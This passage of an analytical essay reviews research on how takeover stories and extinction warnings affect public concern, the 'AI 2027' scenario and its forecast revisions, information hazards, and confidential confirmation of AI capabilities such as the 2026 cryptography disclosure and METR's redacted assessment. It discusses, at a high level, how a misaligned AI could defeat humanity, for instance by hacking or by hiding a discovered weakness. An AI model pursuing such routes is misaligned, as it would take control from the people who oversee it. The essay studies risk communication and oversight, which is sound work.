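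These results are weaker than they look because the survey had no control group. People who are asked the same question again right after watching a news item about AI and extinction can easily guess what answer the researchers hope for. The survey also didn't measure whether the change lasted.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans and reported the results in *AI X-risk in the News*. Longer articles and more trusted outlets tended to have larger effects, with some exceptions. A *Time* article by Yudkowsky raised the mean estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, while another *Time* article, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4. The outlet's reputation is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. But the articles had different authors and arguments, and only 50 people read each, so the results don't show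 that the gap came from how specific either article was.

Hoes and Gilardi ran much better controlled experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people for three studies, two in the United States and one divided between the United States and the United Kingdom, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, except for a control group, which saw none. To keep the style constant, the researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

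The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people rated as more likely than existential harms regardless of which headlines they had seen. In the second study, however, people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third study, with 4,800 people, found no such drop.

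This is good evidence against the idea that hearing about extinction makes individuals forget about present harms. It also suggests that warnings of extinction don't discredit other warnings about AI, since people in the first study became slightly more inclined to believe in the immediate harms. But the participants read headlines rather than attack stories, and a headline about extinction has little room for the exotic details that might make a story sound like science fiction.

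*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments also leave open how talk of extinction affects funding and the attention of regulators. A government office with ten staff might neglect present harms even if every voter still cared about them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts the claim that talk of extinction causes hype and investment that then crowd out other concerns. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

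### Victims, statistics and longer descriptions

Stories raised concern more than statistics did in an experiment that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. Ward's team wrote pairs of short texts about dangers such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons designed with AI. One text in each pair followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics about the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, each read one text. Every text increased concern, but the victim stories increased it significantly more. Participants also rated the victim stories as more vivid, and this statistically accounted for their greater effect on concern.

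The most compelling text was a story about a victim of a chemical weapon, the only text set in a hypothetical future rather than based on a news report. This suggests that an imagined event can move people at least as much as real ones. But none of the texts was about takeover, and a story about one victim gives a different kind of detail from a story about how AI wins. One reader of the results replied that making extinction risks too specific seems to backfire, but offered no data.

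The closest thing to a test of specificity is a survey of 403 Americans in October 2025, described in Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* on the website Clearer Thinking. The survey asked about 16 possible worries, including superintelligence. A random half of respondents saw a one-sentence definition of each worry, and the others saw the same sentence followed by a longer description with examples. On a scale from 0 to 4, average concern was 0.14 points higher with the longer descriptions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

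The survey was too small to establish Travis M.'s conclusion that detail doesn't meaningfully raise concern. If people's average scores had a standard deviation of one point, a survey of this size would have had only about a 29% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.14. The longer descriptions also weren't uniformly alarming, since the one about biased AI added that human judgement is often biased too. And because the comparison averages over all 16 worries, it doesn't show how detail affected concern about superintelligence, which ranked 13th.

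Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall.

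The method ranks messages against one another, so a message that comes last may still be better than silence. The test also varied the theme of the messages, not the amount of detail. Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations for the low ranking, including that people avoid reminders of death and that "AI 2027" feels unrealistic to people who underestimate exponential growth. Their test didn't check any of these explanations, and they favour campaigning on everyday worries, the approach that ranked highest. One result fits poorly with Ward's, because it shows that a personal story doesn't always help. A first-person line about a chatbot that seemed a good therapist until it made the user doubt reality was so unpopular that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme.

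None of these studies isolates the effect of specificity. There seems to be no published experiment that varies only how AI takes over in a story or how much of the plot the story gives. Researchers could test both by giving each participant one of four versions of an article, with either ordinary or exotic means and either an outline or a full plot. They should then ask participants whether AI could defeat humanity, whether the author seems credible, and how worried they are about nearer dangers. Assuming the same standard deviation of one point, the experiment would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 points.

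### How worried people already are

Most Americans do not dismiss the danger. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, found that 73% of adults said they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. The poll does not show whether stories, news or anything else caused these concerns.

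In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. So a story could convince people without changing what they ask of politicians.

The Existential Risk Observatory has also asked Americans, without mentioning AI, to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in a later survey in 2026. The samples are small (300 people), and the Observatory calls the measure rough. Answers such as "robots" counted as AI, so some respondents may well have been thinking of a film.

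### Three published scenarios

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, is openly a short story. Its title echoes the catchphrase of Clippy, the animated paperclip assistant in older versions of Microsoft Office. It describes an AI that becomes dangerous very quickly, and it links to real research papers throughout. Gwern offers it as an exercise in imagining where known methods might lead.

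*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, is also a story, but it is set in the immediate future and told more like a report. Clymer says that it is not a prediction and that he expects slower progress. He chose one of the worst futures he finds plausible, as a warning, so the story doesn't represent the full range of plausible futures.

Both stories did well with readers who were already interested. Around September 2025, they were the two highest-rated of the 44 posts listed under LessWrong's *AI Risk Concrete Stories*. Clymer's had 139 comments and Gwern's had 120. Many people on the LessWrong forum already worry about AI, so its ratings are weak evidence of how other people would react.

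"AI 2027" reached far more people. Its main authors were Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the writer Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The scenario combines a story with a panel of numerical forecasts, and supplements explain the reasoning behind them. Much of the plot is about institutions, with companies and countries racing one another, an employee leaking a memo, and a committee voting on whether to slow down. The story then splits into two endings. In the one the authors thought more likely, the race continues and AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

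Lifland says the authors wrote AI 2027 to fill a gap, to help people who agreed with them decide what to work on, and to reach a wide audience, because a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and people are more likely to finish it. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people read it, including the American vice president, J. D. Vance. An opinion column in The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), described it as essentially carefully researched science fiction, but still considered Kokotajlo's forecast seriously. Its resemblance to fiction didn't stop people from reading it, but whether it changed their minds is unknown, because website visits don't measure readers' views before and after.

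### What the "AI 2027" authors have revised

Many people took the title as a confident prediction. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the authors complain that several newspapers did so too, and then reported that the authors had postponed the end of the world. In fact 2027 was close to what the authors thought the single most likely year. A most likely year can come well before the median, the date with an even chance on either side, because the later possibilities are spread over decades. These were their medians for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work:

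| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecasts then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", from late 2029 to mid-2028. (A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.) FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting group that had expected slower progress from the start, observed that the authors moved closer to its view during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland then shifted back towards expecting faster progress.

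By the summer of 2026, AI Futures Project judged that AI was progressing at about 70 to 90% of the speed in its scenario. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also lists what the group got wrong. In the story, China merges its AI projects into one national effort, but it apparently had not done so. AI companies' security was worse than the group had expected, at least against AI agents. The group's largest error was about how much public attention AI would get, though it suspects that it chose a poor survey to measure this.

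Readers have only been able to check the claims about the pace of progress and the reaction to it. The takeover comes later in the story, and a scenario that correctly predicts when AI learns to write software could still be wrong about whether AI could defeat humanity. Readers impressed by the accurate early chapters should be careful not to trust the ending for that reason.

### Choices for a writer

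A writer who wants to avoid the science-fiction objection can use mundane means, such as money, persuasion and ordinary hacking. This suits Karnofsky's argument, which needs only AI of human-level ability in large numbers. A writer who uses exotic means must first show that the technology is possible, as happened with nanotechnology, and risks losing readers over a detail the argument may not need. "AI 2027" names a weapon for the final killing, but Lifland says he and his co-authors thought the outcome was overdetermined by then, because misaligned AI was already running everything.

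However, a story made only of ordinary events can be less realistic than a strange one. Lifland gives the example of a very surprising event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in a story running from 2025 to 2030 is 84%. Lifland thinks "AI 2027" probably had too few surprises of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar compromise when they toned down Sable to make it believable. Readers may also think of a way to stop each ordinary method of attack and conclude that people would cope. A writer can reduce both problems by saying that the methods shown are a minimum and that real events would be stranger.

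Telling several stories should make an author look less certain. "AI 2027" has two endings partly for this reason, and partly because its authors wanted to work out what success would take. They struggled to write a good ending that didn't depend on luck, which taught them something about their own views. But the second ending didn't prevent the misleading headlines. The year in the title was easier to remember than the alternatives in the text, so a writer who wants to seem uncertain should probably express that uncertainty in the title first.

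What readers can reasonably hold against a scenario depends on whether it is presented as fiction or as a forecast. Gwern's story is fiction, so nobody can fault it because its events haven't happened, but it can never earn credit for being right. "AI 2027" is a forecast and can earn that credit, but the press reports it whenever the forecast changes. AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Although it isn't about how AI would win, one reader on the EA Forum suspected that much of it was still too "out there" to persuade policymakers.

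## Arguing for a danger without publishing the method

Fear of ridicule is one reason to leave the mechanism out of a takeover story. Another is that a story detailed enough to convince sceptics might also help somebody carry out the attack.

### Two persuasion paradoxes

Nielsen describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to argue about existential risk. One, discussed earlier, is that a path people can describe doesn't require superhuman intelligence. The other two are about what happens when people read the argument.

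The best argument for a risk of extinction can itself add to the risk. The most direct way to argue for the risk is to describe a path to extinction, and each added detail strengthens the argument. But a path detailed enough to convince a careful reader is also a set of instructions. Nielsen's example is an antimatter bomb. Working instructions for making one cheaply would persuade readers much more than the suggestion that a superintelligence might find some, but publishing them would create the danger the author was warning about. Even showing that antimatter is slightly easier to make than people thought would be a small step toward that danger. Nielsen compares the author to an employee whose boss has asked them to make the case for their own firing, and who has good reason to do it badly. He understands why critics are frustrated that warnings about AI are vague, but he thinks the vagueness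 is "something to celebrate and preserve".

This paradox affects some routes much more than others. A reader could misuse a detailed account of an engineered pathogen, but Kulveit and colleagues could publish their whole argument about economic capture without giving anybody a weapon. Instructions that almost anyone could follow also wouldn't quite support the ability claim, because they would show that people could destroy the world, not that AI systems could take control of it. The rough outlines Shulman asks for mostly avoid the problem, because saying that an AI would break into a company's computers doesn't teach anyone how to do it.

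The other paradox is that a strong enough argument that a disaster is coming tends to prevent it. Nielsen thinks that if someone had published a convincing argument around 1940 that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, people would have been much less likely to develop and use them. His real-world example is climate change, where fear of the consequences has helped renewable energy grow by about 15% a year, while fossil fuels have grown by a few percent at most.

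An argument that a technology is dangerous can help avert the danger if the people who control the technology act on the argument, but it can also create risk if even one reader misuses it. This suggests sharing it privately with those who control the technology. Nielsen also points out that the paradoxes hold whether the fears are justified or "total baloney", so an author's silence about the details is not evidence for or against the danger.

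### The section Nielsen cut

Nielsen (2026) followed his own advice when he published the text of a January talk in *Which Future?* in February 2026. He left out a section about specific viruses that could cause a pandemic. The material was already public, and he thought it made the talk more concrete, but he saw "no good reason to collect and present such details in public". He knew that critics can call a discussion of risk too vague without the details and irresponsible with them, and decided that omitting them was better.

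Bostrom calls this kind of danger an "information hazard", a risk that arises from spreading true information. Even public information can pose this risk, because facts scattered across many papers take time and skill to find, and gathering them in one place saves later readers that work. Nielsen says the missing section also showed how moderately worrying discoveries can combine into something much worse, which is another reason to be careful about collecting them.

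Withholding a method reduces the hazard but doesn't remove it, because people can still learn from a hint that there is something to find. Nielsen tells the story of Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, who said that there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. Taylor kept the method to himself, but after the writer John McPhee published his comments in a book, at least two people were prompted to develop plausible designs. They would still have needed fissile material, which governments control fairly well.

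### What secrecy costs

Readers can't check a method that hasn't been published. A physicist could examine Yudkowsky's claims about nanotechnology only because Yudkowsky had named the technology. If Yudkowsky had said only that he knew of a method too dangerous to name, nobody could have shown him that it was further away than he thought.

Secrecy also shields unsound attack paths from scrutiny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the writers who claim to have found a detailed path to defeating humanity have found a sound one. Writers with a sound path call it too dangerous to publish 90% of the time. The others say the same 60% of the time, because they are bluffing or mistaken. A reader who hears the claim should then raise the chance that the path is sound from 20% to only about 27%.

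The author could instead show the path privately to a referee. If the referee would approve 90% of sound paths and 5% of unsound ones, approval should raise the reader's estimate that the path is sound from 27% to 87%. If the referee is the author's friend and would approve half of the unsound paths, the estimate should rise only to 40%. Private review therefore depends on whether readers have good reason to trust the referee.

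### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

In December 2026 two AI companies and several government agencies told the public about a dangerous discovery without revealing the method. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography (the mathematics that keeps data private) already in use. It gave no details. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

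Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the American government. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

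Anthropic had been much more open about less dangerous results. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two improved attacks in detail, one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

Cryptography suits this kind of confirmation unusually well, because a checker can often test a result without knowing how it was achieved. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that a full attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. In principle, a checker could even do without the code, by encrypting a message with a new key and asking whoever claims the attack to decrypt it. In the sixteenth century, Niccolò Tartaglia similarly kept his method for solving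 cubic equations to himself and proved that he could solve them by answering a rival's problems in a public contest.

Subtler results are harder to check. If an attack is only somewhat faster than earlier ones, it may still be too slow for anyone to run to the end. A computer can check a formal proof that the attack works, but human experts often still have to check that the proof establishes the right statement. Since nobody has said what kind of weakness the companies found, the public can't tell how easy it was to confirm.

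The confirmation was also less independent than the number of organisations involved suggests. Britain's agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not publicly explain how it checked the result. The two companies found weaknesses separately, but it is unclear from their statement whether they found the same ones. However, Anthropic and OpenAI also acted as if the danger was real, and brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Because this is expensive, it is better evidence than a statement alone.

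Secrecy still caused confusion. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published unrelated research on a theoretical quantum attack, and at first the public couldn't tell whether the warning was about that research. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

These events illustrate Nielsen's second paradox, because a warning changed people's behaviour and may prevent the harm it described. It worked without a published method because the people who had to act could get the details privately or had reason to trust those who had seen them.

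The case shows that people can credibly confirm an AI's capability without revealing the method. But it isn't evidence about whether AI could take over, because the companies' researchers learned of the weaknesses and reported them, and defenders began to respond. A hostile AI would have to find such a weakness, keep it secret, and use it to gain control that people couldn't take back.

### METR's redacted assessment

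A capability that takes expert judgement to assess is harder to confirm. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main conclusion was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

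METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about what it implied overall. So METR was largely reporting a judgement rather than a fact, and outsiders can't form their own judgement without the evidence.

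Outsiders also can't easily tell why a company keeps something secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety information: it could help malicious people, or it could be commercially sensitive. Information that would speed up competitors could both increase the danger from AI and cost Anthropic money, so either motive could explain redacting it.

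A third party can still correct what a company tells the public. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up its research by less than double. A fuller, unpublished version gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR read the fuller version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator. The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain Anthropic was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

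The terms of access matter too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto its publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But when a company has a veto, the published reviews may be a biased selection, because the company could have blocked unfavourable ones.

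Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She accepts that outsiders must generally trust evaluators not to lie, but doesn't think they should have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. She admits that some secrecy is unavoidable, and that METR didn't publish the prompts or code behind its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

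### What a trusted checker could confirm

To support the ability claim, a trusted checker could confirm many individual capabilities. The checker could build a well-defended computer network and report whether an AI got in, or set a laboratory design problem and report whether the answer worked, without publishing how the AI did either. This would be evidence about the early steps of a route, and could show that a writer's claim about a particular step was more than speculation.

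No checker could similarly confirm that these capabilities would be enough to defeat humanity. The final stage can't be tested safely, and the result would depend on how governments, companies and ordinary people responded. A cryptographer who can confirm a weakness has no special knowledge of how they would respond. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods even for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that most of companies' claims about the risk are too imprecise to verify.

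Suppose that a takeover requires three capabilities, each with an independent 80% chance of being within an AI's reach, and that an AI with all three would have a 10% chance of overcoming people's response. The chance of a successful takeover is then about 5%. If a perfectly reliable checker confirmed all three capabilities, that chance would rise to 10%. More checks of the capabilities could not raise it above 10%, because the remaining doubt is about the response.

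The closest thing to a check on a whole attack story would be a panel of sceptical experts who read it in confidence and reported which stages they believed. To limit the hazard, the organisers might show each expert only one stage, but then nobody would check whether the stages fitted together. The panel would also need to publish how many stories it had rejected, because one approval out of two stories would mean something very different from one out of two hundred.
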